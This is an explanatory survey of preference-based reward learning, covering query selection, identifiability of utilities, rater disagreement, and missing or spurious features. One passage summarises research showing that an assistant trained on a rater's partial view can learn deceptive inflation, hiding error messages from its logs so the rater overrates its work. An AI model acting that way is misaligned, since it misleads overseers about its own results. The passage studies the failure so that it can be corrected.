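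Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare rules for choosing queries. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement for all its experiments because it had reliably produced the best policies in that comparison. Disagreement did less well in the 2017 ablation, which suggests that its usefulness depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

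### Why a neural posterior is hard to sample

To calculate information gain, the program needs samples from the posterior, which are easy to draw when there are only four weights. But a small reward network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, and each sampling step would have to run every clip the rater has judged through a new version of the network. The network's posterior also lacks the log-concavity that kept the linear case simple, so it may have many peaks, and a short run of samples may miss most of them.

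An ensemble avoids sampling by training a few networks separately and treating them as the samples. Each added network takes more computation, so programs usually use three or five. A Gaussian approximation can supply any number of samples, but it needs a covariance for every pair of parameters, which comes to about 29 million numbers for the small network above.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make the table much smaller. Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on earlier findings that a network can often solve a task when its parameters vary in only a few directions. It works as follows:

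1. Train the reward network on a small set of answered queries, and save its parameters after each training step.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the saved parameters varied most. From now on, the parameters are θ = θ* + Az, where θ* is the end point of the training, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z holds the distance moved along each one.
3. Keep a Gaussian distribution over z, whose covariance table has only 40,000 entries.
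4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a complete reward network, and use the 100 networks to calculate the information gain of every available query.
5. Ask the best query, update the Gaussian with the answer, and return to step 4.

The update uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard robotics tool for estimating a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is z and each answer is a measurement. Before each answer, the filter gives a probability p that the rater will choose clip A over clip B. If y is 1 when she chooses A and 0 when she chooses B, her answer moves the mean of z by K(y − p). The gain K is larger when z is more uncertain and when a small change in z would noticeably change p.

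For a very easy pair, p is close to 0 or 1 and hardly responds to small changes in z, so K is close to zero. An accidental tap on such a pair therefore has little effect, unlike in the plain gradient step above. But a filter that is confidently wrong will also respond slowly to the rater's corrections.

### Results with information gain

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 sets of recorded trajectories from D4RL, a standard collection for training policies without new trials. The recordings show simulated robots running and hopping, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and an agent finding its way through mazes. Each method used 60 queries about segments of 50 steps, and a simulated rater answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. They compared the method with four others, which were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which gets different predictions from one network by randomly switching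 off some of its units), and two approximations to the posterior, the Laplace approximation and one that samples only the network's last layer.

PreferenceEKF predicted the rater's answers to new queries as well as or better than all four competitors, on average over the 12 tasks and 12 repetitions of each. In most tasks, the version that chose queries by information gain did best. But the version with random queries also matched or beat the competitors, so part of the advantage comes from how the method learns rather than how it chooses queries. PreferenceEKF still led when every method used only five sampled networks.

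Zhou and Biyik also tried disagreement and entropy as selection rules. Only information gain matched or beat random selection for all five learning methods. This is useful evidence because disagreement has been the usual rule in the field, though the simulated rater again followed exactly the choice model that information gain assumes.

The method was about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as sampling the last layer, mainly because it processes each answer once, while the others retrain on all earlier answers. Its predicted probabilities were also fairly reliable. On one walking task, it had the lowest calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) and came second to the ensemble on another measure of accuracy.

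The better reward estimates did not lead to better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards learned by each method, the policies all performed about as well as each other, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Sixty answers may have been enough for every method, or the recordings may have limited what any policy could learn.

None of the five methods predicted preferences well when the answers came from many human raters. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the raters, which a Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak. They also don't know whether the approach will work for much larger reward networks. To handle images, they first had to convert each one into a shorter list of numbers with an existing network, because the computation needed for the filter's update grows with the cube of the size of its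 observations.

All the queries came from a fixed pool of recordings, and policy training began only after the last query. Even if the policy learned to stop waiting at doorways, the pool would still contain recordings of waiting. The experiments show that choosing queries by information gain is computationally practical for a small neural reward function, but they don't test it in the loop that Christiano and colleagues used, where each answer changes what the agent does next.

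## What can comparisons determine, and what do they leave open?

Suppose the café owner never changed her mind and answered as many queries as the engineer liked. Her utility function is identifiable if her answers would eventually single it out, and only partially identifiable if several functions would still fit her answers however many she gave.

Having too few answers is a different problem. In the three-candidate example, the balanced weights still had a probability of 0.333 after one answer, but a longer and more varied series of queries would have identified the correct candidate. When two candidates give every answer the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies both of their probabilities by the same factor each time, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value however many answers are collected.

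A wrong choice model is a separate problem from partial identifiability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes the two for learning from demonstrations. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the model of the demonstrator is right, and a wrong model can lead the learner to a mistaken reward function. Theorems about identifiability mostly assume that the choice model is right, so they describe the best case.

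### Scale and direction

Because β and w appear in the choice model only as a product, the engineer cannot tell a careful owner with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences, however many questions the owner answers. Both owners rank the delivery plans the same way, but the difference matters when the engineer weighs utility against something else, as Boutilier did when he deducted 0.02 for each question. Doubling w and halving β would double the apparent benefit of asking, while the deduction would stay at 0.02.

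Comparisons don't fix the zero of the scale either, since a constant added to every utility cancels when two options are compared. The engineer therefore can't tell from the answers whether the recorded runs are all excellent or all dreadful. If the owner wants to know whether to send the robot out at all, the engineer has to include "no delivery" among the options.

Comparisons determine even the product βw only along directions in which the options differ. Every query like A versus B trades one unit of speed for one unit of distance, so only the difference between the two weights affects the answer. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3) both give the fast run an advantage of 2.4, and they predict the same answers to every query of this kind. But they can predict different answers for other pairs of runs. Between (4, 0) and (0, 14), an owner with the first weights prefers the fast run by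 0.4, while an owner with the second prefers the slow run by 0.6.

The earlier examples excluded (0.9, 0.3) by requiring the weights to add up to 1 and setting β to 1, but neither condition came from the owner's answers. If the engineer still requires the weights to add up to 1 but doesn't know β, weights of (0.6, 0.4) with β = 3 fit the answers exactly as well as (0.8, 0.2) with β = 1. A unit of speed is worth 1.5 units of distance under the first weights and 4 under the second.

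A query with a different exchange rate resolves this. In a long series of choices between (4, 0) and (0, 14), with β = 1, the owner would choose the fast run 60% of the time if her weights were (0.8, 0.2) and 35% of the time if they were (0.9, 0.3). With k features, the engineer needs queries whose feature differences cover k independent directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that users of a learned reward function should normalise it or rely only on the comparisons and rankings it implies.

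A pool of clips can fail this requirement without anyone noticing. If every recorded run took place in dry weather, no pair of clips differs in rain, and the weight on rain stays at its prior. Active selection can't help, because no query in the pool provides information about that weight.

The same limit applies to language models, where a rater usually compares two responses to the same prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) restricts its analysis to the directions that the queried pairs span, since the comparisons contain no information about the others. Even in the spanned directions, comparisons determine the reward only up to an offset for each prompt, so a learned score can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that utilities are comparable only between items or features that similar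 training comparisons connect, which is a problem for datasets that compare poems only with poems.

### Order and strength

If an owner never made mistakes, her answers would give only the order of the utilities and not their spacing, so in that respect she would reveal less than an owner who does make mistakes. Suppose a cancelled delivery, a slow one and a perfect one have utilities of either (0, 1, 3) or (0, 2, 3). She ranks them the same way in both cases, but an even gamble between a cancelled delivery and a perfect one has an expected utility of 1.5, which is higher than the slow delivery's utility only in the first case.

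Now let the owner answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. If the utilities are (0, 1, 3), she prefers the slow delivery to a cancellation 73% of the time and the perfect delivery to the slow one 88% of the time. If they are (0, 2, 3), the two percentages change places. In general, when she chooses A over B with probability p,

U_A − U_B = (1/β) ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The engineer can recover all the utilities up to an additive constant by comparing every run with one reference run. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove the corresponding result for trajectories in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They conclude that comparisons with this kind of noise leave less ambiguity than comparisons without it, but warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to know every p exactly.

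The warning is serious because the formula uses how often the owner makes mistakes to infer how large the difference between two options is. Suppose she instead taps the wrong button 10% of the time, however large the difference. Every percentage is then 90%, so we can learn only the order of her preferences from them.

Suppose, less drastically, that larger differences in utility do make mistakes rarer, but the engineer doesn't know by how much. From percentages of 73% and 88%, the engineer can then conclude only that the step from slow to perfect is larger than the step from cancelled to slow. That is enough to prefer the even gamble to a certain slow delivery, but not to decide whether a gamble with a one in four chance of a perfect delivery is also better. That gamble is worth 0.75 if the utilities are (0, 1, 3) and 1.25 if they are (0, 1, 5), while a slow delivery is worth 1 in both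 cases. Both sets of utilities fit the percentages, and the only reason to favour the first is the assumption of a logistic curve.

The engineer can also learn how strong the owner's preferences are without relying on her mistakes. If her utility is a weighted sum of features and he can show her runs with any exchange rate between the features, error-free answers let him estimate her own rate as precisely as he likes. This determines the direction of w, and therefore the relative size of every difference in utility. The information about strength comes from the assumption of linearity. Alternatively, he can ask her to choose between gambles over whole runs, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices determine the returns up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant, without a model of error. But these questions are harder to understand,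 and the result assumes that she evaluates gambles by their expected utility.

### Hidden differences

The logistic formula also needs β to be the same for every query. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption. A rater may overlook a difference that she would care about if she noticed it, for example when the robot brushes against a pram at the edge of the frame. Xing writes the log-odds of an answer as

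η + β × (difference in utility),

where β measures how much attention the rater gives to that particular pair, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first clip. If she chooses each of two clips half the time, they may be almost equally good, or one may be much better in a way she rarely sees. The standard model always draws the first conclusion.

More answers to the same queries don't determine the utilities. Suppose η is zero and the comparisons of the three deliveries produce the percentages that go with utilities of (0, 1, 3). Utilities of (0, 2, 3) fit them just as well if β is 0.5 for slow against cancelled, 2 for perfect against slow, and 1 for perfect against cancelled. Xing proves that any utilities that put every compared pair in the right order can fit if β is chosen separately for each pair. If the defaults can also vary freely between pairs, any utilities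 can fit, so the answers don't even determine the order.

This result allows β to take any value for any pair, though a real rater's β is unlikely to vary that freely. It still matters in practice because the distinctions people find hard to see are often the ones the engineer most needs to learn about. Low attention increases the number of answers needed even when β is known. If run A is either better or worse than run B by δ, and βδ is only 0.1, Xing's bound implies that no method can tell which with 95% reliability from fewer than 324 answers.

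Extra measurements can distinguish between the two explanations of an even split. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, and averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. These figures may not apply to preferences, because the task was perceptual and people may also take a long time over a choice when both options matter to them.

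### Reward functions that look the same

In reinforcement learning, different step rewards can produce the same returns. Here is a tiny version of the delivery task, in which each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before:

| Move | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Café to corner | 0 | 9 |
| Corner to customer | 10 | 0 |
| Corner back to café | 0 | −10 |

The first reward function gives the robot a reward for delivering lunch. The second gives it a reward for reaching the corner and a penalty for turning back. A direct delivery has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the second. A robot that goes to the corner, comes back and stays at the café gets 0 under both, because under the second function the penalty cancels the reward for reaching the corner. Every complete run that starts at the café has the same return under both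 functions, so the owner's choices between complete runs cannot distinguish them.

This change is called potential shaping. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the table, Φ is 10 at the corner and 0 elsewhere. Over a complete run, the intermediate Φ terms cancel, so the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state.

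Skalse and colleagues show exactly which reward functions remain possible when a rater compares complete runs according to the Bradley–Terry model with known β. They are the ones that differ from the true reward function only by potential shaping, with the same Φ at every possible starting state, and by arbitrary changes to the rewards for moves that the robot can never reach. Neither kind of change affects the ranking of policies as long as the task stays the same.

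Comparing clips is more informative than comparing complete runs. A clip of the robot driving to the corner would earn 9 under the second reward function and nothing under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible move exactly, provided that the clips can have any length. Their proof compares a single move with a clip of length zero, which cannot be shown to a rater. If all the clips last two seconds, adding 0.1 to the reward for every second raises both returns by 0.2, so the rater's answers stay the same. But if a run ends when the robot delivers lunch, a large enough bonus for each second makes it worthwhile to keep driving and never arrive. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work.

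These results also assume that raters judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues found that identifiability improves if raters judge it by its regret instead, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which extends the analysis to comparisons with four possible answers.

Skalse and colleagues offer a general test for whether an ambiguity matters, which is to check whether all the reward functions that would produce the same data lead to the same decision. Bradley–Terry comparisons pass this test when the aim is an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons of clips fail it in some environments, for the reason the even gamble illustrated.

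### A different street

The test can give a different result when the environment changes. Suppose the robot learned its reward function in a district without trams, and the café then opens a branch beside a tram line. No run in the old district crossed tram tracks, so any reward for crossing them fits the owner's answers. Skalse and colleagues point out that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way rather than another. Assuming a linear utility function is one such bias. The function scores the crossing by the features that the crossing shares with familiar moves, and this works only as well as those features describe what is bad about trams.

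Shaping can also do harm in a new setting. It preserves the optimal policy even if the streets change, but this guarantee requires Φ to be zero wherever a run ends. Suppose roadworks force the program to end any run that reaches the corner, and the only other route takes four moves. The first reward function gives the detour a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 and the corner a return of 0. The second also gives the detour 7.29, but it gives the corner 9, so the robot drives to the roadworks and stops.

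Comparisons of finished runs avoid one ambiguity of demonstrations. Suppose a shortcut is equally likely to lead to an empty alley, where the reward is 4, or a crowded one, where it is −2. A person steering a robot decides whether to take the shortcut before she knows which alley it will be, so her decision reflects only the average reward of 1. She would make the same decision if the rewards were 0 for the empty alley and 2 for the crowded one. But if the chance of a crowded alley later rises to 90%, the average becomes −1.4 under the first pair of rewards and 1.8 under the second.

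Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave a reward function almost unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. The ambiguity affects every source of data that depends on the reward only through its average over the possible results of an action. A rater who compares a run that ended in the empty alley with one that ended in the crowded alley sees the results themselves, and her answers show that she prefers the empty one. For comparisons, a new environment is therefore risky mainly because of moves that no training run could include.

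### When the rater sees only part of the run

The owner may not see everything that affects her lunches. Suppose the robot's camera cuts out in an underpass. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it kept its distance, which would be worth 2 to her, and a 10% chance that it pushed through the crowd, which would be worth −4. When she judges the recording, she values the missing stretch at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, whatever the robot did. The learner assumes that she saw the whole run, so it assigns 1.4 to both kinds of behaviour. Pushing through saves a minute, which shows on the clock, so the robot learns to push.

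*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this situation in general. The rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can observe, and compares the expected returns under that belief. Standard training finds the policy whose runs look best to her. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, then the learned policy has at least one of two faults compared with the optimal one. The first, which they call deceptive inflation, is that it makes her overestimate its return by more. The second, which they call overjustification, is that it sacrifices real return so that she underestimates its return by less. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

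In both of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads only a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If the rater thinks a silent log means the assistant probably never tried a second installation, she prefers it to a log showing a failure, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. In the second, a successful installation produces no message, and a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to fill the log with details that she would prefer not to read.

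An engineer who knew the rater's beliefs could correct for them, but some ambiguity could remain. In the underpass, the owner's answers determine only a weighted average, 0.9 times the value of keeping a distance plus 0.1 times the value of pushing through, which equals 1.4. Values of 2 and −4 give this average, but so do 1 and 5, which would make pushing through the robot's best option. Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those changes to the returns that leave all such averages unchanged and that some reward function could produce. The second condition can remove the ambiguity entirely. For example, if the reward function must score a close pass in the underpass like one on the open street, where the owner can see it, her other answers determine its value.

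In four small tests with simulated raters, standard training never produced the optimal policy. A version given the rater's beliefs produced it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. They also show that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. The correction would be difficult to apply to real raters, because nobody has a complete list of what a person believes about the things she didn't see.

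### One utility function for many raters

Most large datasets pool answers from many people, so a single utility function has to represent all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the utility function, including who gave them.

In their main example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for lower-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Users gain 1.2 units on average, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives including it a utility 1.39 lower than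 leaving it out.

Now suppose the 20% gain only 2 units, so the average effect is a loss of 0.4. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, their answers stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons, pooled in this way, can't always determine which option has the higher average utility.

If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins against the others. Maximum likelihood adjusts the utilities until each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. An option with a higher utility has a higher predicted share, so ranking by utility gives the same order as ranking by wins.

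The Borda count can put an option first even though a majority prefers another. Suppose 48 of 100 customers rank three delivery runs A, B, C, 12 rank them A, C, B, and 40 rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, B scores 128 and A scores 120, although 60 customers prefer A to B.

| Pair | Share that prefers the first run |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
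| B or C | 88% |

Run A beats both B and C, with 60% against each. Run B gets 40% against A and 88% against C, so its total is 128 to A's 120, and the learned utility function ranks B first. The choice of runs to compare therefore affects the result, since A would have won if C had been left out. Customers can also gain by answering strategically. If the 48 customers in the largest group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 80 and A would come first.

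Whether A or B is better on average depends on how strongly each group feels, which these answers don't measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can be wrong even when a majority chooses the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Xing obtains nearly the same three percentages from a rater who is always more likely to choose the better option but is far more attentive when comparing B with C than on the other pairs. The pooled frequencies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

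Comparisons can show that no single utility function fits them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the example, the two steps add up to about 2.4, but the direct comparison gives 0.4. Xing looked for such discrepancies in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds didn't fit any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. The misfit also amounted to only about 0.003 bits per vote, so a single ranking loses very little of the information in these votes. However, a small misfit doesn't make the ranking a measure of average utility. With only two options, as with the Pell Grant,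 any percentage fits perfectly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches the ranking by average utility when each person's deviation from the average has the same distribution for every option and is independent across options. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because people disagree about it far more than about most other content.

One way to detect such disagreement is to fit a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In a test of this method, some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the more harmless one. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness answers and 77% for the harmlessness answers, but 53% for the two together. This drop revealed the conflict, even though the method had no data on which instructions each rater had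 followed.

On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard utility function preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Judging each response by the pessimistic end of its distribution reduced this to 13% for one version of the method and 20% for another, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

These distributions have their own identifiability problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't uniquely determine both the mean and the spread of each option's utility. For example, doubling both for every option changes no choice probability. The proposed remedy adds judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds, which set the zero and unit that comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the first 84%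 of the time and the second 50% of the time. If its utility is normally distributed, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

An engineer who knows which rater gave each answer can, for example, estimate how far to trust each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies experts of unknown reliability, some of whom may be contrary, meaning that they systematically choose the worse option. A fixed set of comparisons determines the rewards and the levels of trust only up to a shift and a change of scale, which can be negative. If the engineer reverses every reward and also treats reliable experts as contrary and contrary experts as reliable, all the predictions stay the same. To choose between the two versions, the learner has to assume from the start that most experts are reliable.

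With enough answers, the engineer could also fit a separate utility function for each person and average the results. But a customer whose choices are very consistent may care a great deal about the robot's behaviour or may simply be careful, and if she is only being careful, the average gives her too much weight. To add up utilities across people, the engineer has to choose a common scale, and their comparisons don't determine which one.

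## What happens when the features are incomplete or wrong?

With a short list of features, the learner has only a few weights to estimate, so a few answers can be enough. The engineer can also read the learned weights. If the weight on speed is negative, he can see that something is wrong before the robot leaves the café. But he has to think of everything that matters to the owner before she answers the first question.

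### One missing feature

Suppose the owner's weights are 0.5 for speed, 0.5 for distance from pedestrians and −0.4 for the noise the robot makes when it rattles on cobblestones. The engineer measures only speed and distance. He made all his recordings on cobblestones, where the noise score is always half the speed score, so her answers depend on speed with a weight of 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. With β = 1, the learner infers weights of (0.3, 0.5), which predict her answers about these recordings as well as her true weights do.

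The error appears when the council lays smooth asphalt and the robot stops rattling:

| Run (speed, distance) | Owner's utility on cobbles | Owner's utility on asphalt | Learned utility on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (6, 1) | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Slow (1, 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

On asphalt she prefers the fast run, but the robot still chooses the slow one. In general,

learned weight ≈ true weight + (weight of the missing feature) × (its change per unit of the listed feature),

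where the other listed features stay constant. If she hated noise three times as much, the learned weight on speed would be 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, and the robot would treat speed as undesirable. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) proves a similar result for a model of how people weigh background statistics against new evidence. The size of the bias there depends partly on how the experimenter designed the questions, and in one example a positive weight comes out as −0.51.

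The rule is only approximate when speed doesn't predict noise exactly. The part of the noise that speed can't predict makes the owner look inconsistent, which shrinks all the weights. A missing feature that is unrelated to the listed ones has only this shrinking effect, so the inferred trade-off between speed and distance stays roughly right.

More answers reduce the random error in the estimated weights but not the bias. If the two clips in each query differ by 2 points in speed and 2 in distance, in random directions, the standard error of the speed weight is about 0.12 after 100 answers and 0.012 after 10,000. The estimate is centred on 0.3 in both cases. The true weight of 0.5 is less than two standard errors away after 100 answers, so it is still plausible under the learner's model. After 10,000 it is about 17 standard errors away. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability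 with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation where the answers were based on accurate features but the learner received distorted versions of them.

The engineer could discover the problem by showing the owner two runs with the same speed and distance, one on cobbles and one on asphalt. The learner predicts an even split, but if the noise scores differ by 2, the owner would choose the quieter run 69% of the time. Active selection by information gain never picks this query, because every candidate set of weights gives each answer a probability of 50%. In simulations, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that missing features lowered accuracy and narrowed the gap between active and random selection.

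Besides adding noise to the feature list, the engineer needs recordings in which speed and noise vary separately. In recordings from cobbled streets alone, the two always change together, so weights of 0.5 on speed and −0.4 on noise fit the answers no better than 0.3 and 0.

The effects of a missing feature can also be hard to tell apart from those of a prejudiced rater. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers models that score applicants. If women are more likely to have done public service, and the model has no feature for it, other features that vary with gender substitute for it. The model's scores then depend on gender even if the raters who supplied the training judgements were unbiased.

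### Gaussian-process utilities

A feature may be on the list but have the wrong form. If the owner likes a moderate speed best, no weight on speed can represent this, because a linear utility always rises or always falls with speed. The engineer could add the square of speed as a feature, but he would have to guess in advance that he needed it.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before the learner receives any answers, it assumes that the utilities of any set of runs follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation between two runs' utilities is close to 1 if their features are nearly the same and falls towards 0 as the features diverge. An answer about one pair therefore changes the estimates for similar runs and has little effect on the rest.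 The learner can learn a utility function of almost any smooth shape and still choose queries by information gain.

The human study used a version of mini-golf. Ten people each gave scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, and a Fetch robot tried to learn which target they liked best. The only features were the speed and angle of the shot. A linear utility reaches its maximum at the edge of the robot's range, so it can never favour a target in the middle. These are the results after 15 queries with each method:

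| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear utility, active queries | 62% | 3.4 |

The prediction figures come from only five test questions per person, on a task that a linear utility with these features was bound to fail. But the ratings show that good queries couldn't make up for the wrong form of utility, since random queries with the Gaussian process did better than active queries with the linear utility. In simulations where the true utility was linear, the linear learner was faster, though the Gaussian process could match its performance.

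The Gaussian process has no weights for the engineer to read, and it requires heavy computation when there are many features. Someone still has to choose those features. Bıyık considers it unrealistic to use the whole trajectory as the input, because a trajectory contains too many numbers. The café owner's dislike of noise would bias this learner too, since it would learn an accurate curve for speed on cobbles and apply that curve to asphalt.

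### Spurious cues

A neural network can learn features from raw measurements, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a short list. But it may predict the rater's answers from something that merely correlates with what she wants. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in simulated robot tasks. They trained reward networks on up to 52,326 comparisons, labelled according to a known reward function, and then trained policies on the learned rewards.

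| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. In those runs, the spoon's distance from the mouth was almost the same as its signed difference in position, which becomes negative beyond the mouth. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movements correlated slightly with high reward, and the policy folded the arm and spun it.

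The test on new pairs didn't reveal these errors because the new pairs came from the same kind of runs, where the misleading cues still predicted the preferences. Training a policy takes the robot to situations where those cues are no longer reliable. The learned reward functions scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the policy search didn't cause the failures.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success in the other two tasks never exceeded 10%. In a test they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues also added comparisons of new runs from the latest policy over 50 rounds, and performance remained poor. This result is less encouraging than those of Christiano and colleagues, whose raters could correct bad behaviour as it appeared.

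When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward network's inputs, successful feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The network gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, as would be expected from the formula for a missing feature, and also relied on irrelevant joint movements. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so that information was essential only for learning what people wanted.

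In the other experiment, they added one feature to the scratching task, recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. This could be computed from measurements the network already received, but the network had not learned to do so, even with more data and more parameters. Adding the feature improved performance drastically. A well-chosen feature can therefore help more than a large number of comparisons.

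*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion, and compares it with a video game in which the coin is always on the right and agents learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies causal inference to language models and gives conditions for avoiding the problem when predicting preferences about new texts. Two of the conditions are that the features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward and that every combination of feature values is possible in the data. If all work-related prompts receive formal answers, for example, no analysis can separate the effect of topic from that of tone.

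A feature that both options share can still matter if it changes what people want from the other features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people want more concise answers when they ask for a summary than when they ask for creative writing. A model that leaves out the type of task has to fit one ideal level of conciseness for both. Adding a fixed bonus for summaries would not help, because it cancels when two summaries are compared. Another problem arises when users write their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialised questions and also like technical detail more, so a model could wrongly infer that everyone who asks such a question wants technical detail.

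A rater's state can also introduce a misleading cue. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters in a certain state consistently favour some style of wording, the reward model will probably learn to reward that style. In its example, the share of raters who prefer one response rises from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the fitted difference in utility. The effect on one pair is tiny, but a policy can exploit it in every response.

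*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) proposes a remedy for language models. It identifies which features people preferred in the original feedback, writes them into the model's standing instructions, and keeps their proportions the same in each round of training. This reportedly eliminated the tendency towards longer answers. But the method can preserve only the features it identifies, so it brings back a kind of feature list.

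Richer feedback can also help a network learn without a list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had a simulated robot arm carry a cup of coffee. Their program compared each demonstration with slightly deformed copies of it, assuming that the person preferred the original. After two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, the network performed about as well as a linear method that was given all the relevant features. Versions that learned from only one or two types of feedback, including preferences alone, did significantly worse.

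### Asking for the reason

A person who picks one of two clips usually knows something about why, but the ordinary query doesn't record this. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask raters to say which option is better on each feature, such as the colour or size of a mushroom, and to describe which features mattered to their overall choice.

They then assume any feature the rater doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. Suppose she compares mushrooms with features (0, 1) and (10, 2), prefers the first, and mentions only the first feature. The program swaps the values of the second feature and records that she would also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1). With six features, two of which she mentions, one answer can produce 15 more comparisons.

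In simulations, this combination needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn an accurate reward function, especially when only a few features mattered. The results were similar when 36 people, 12 for each of three query types, answered 30 queries each. Participants who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only chose an option, though a study with 12 people per group could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. Participants were also applying reward functions that the experimenters had given them, and people may find it harder to explain their own preferences.

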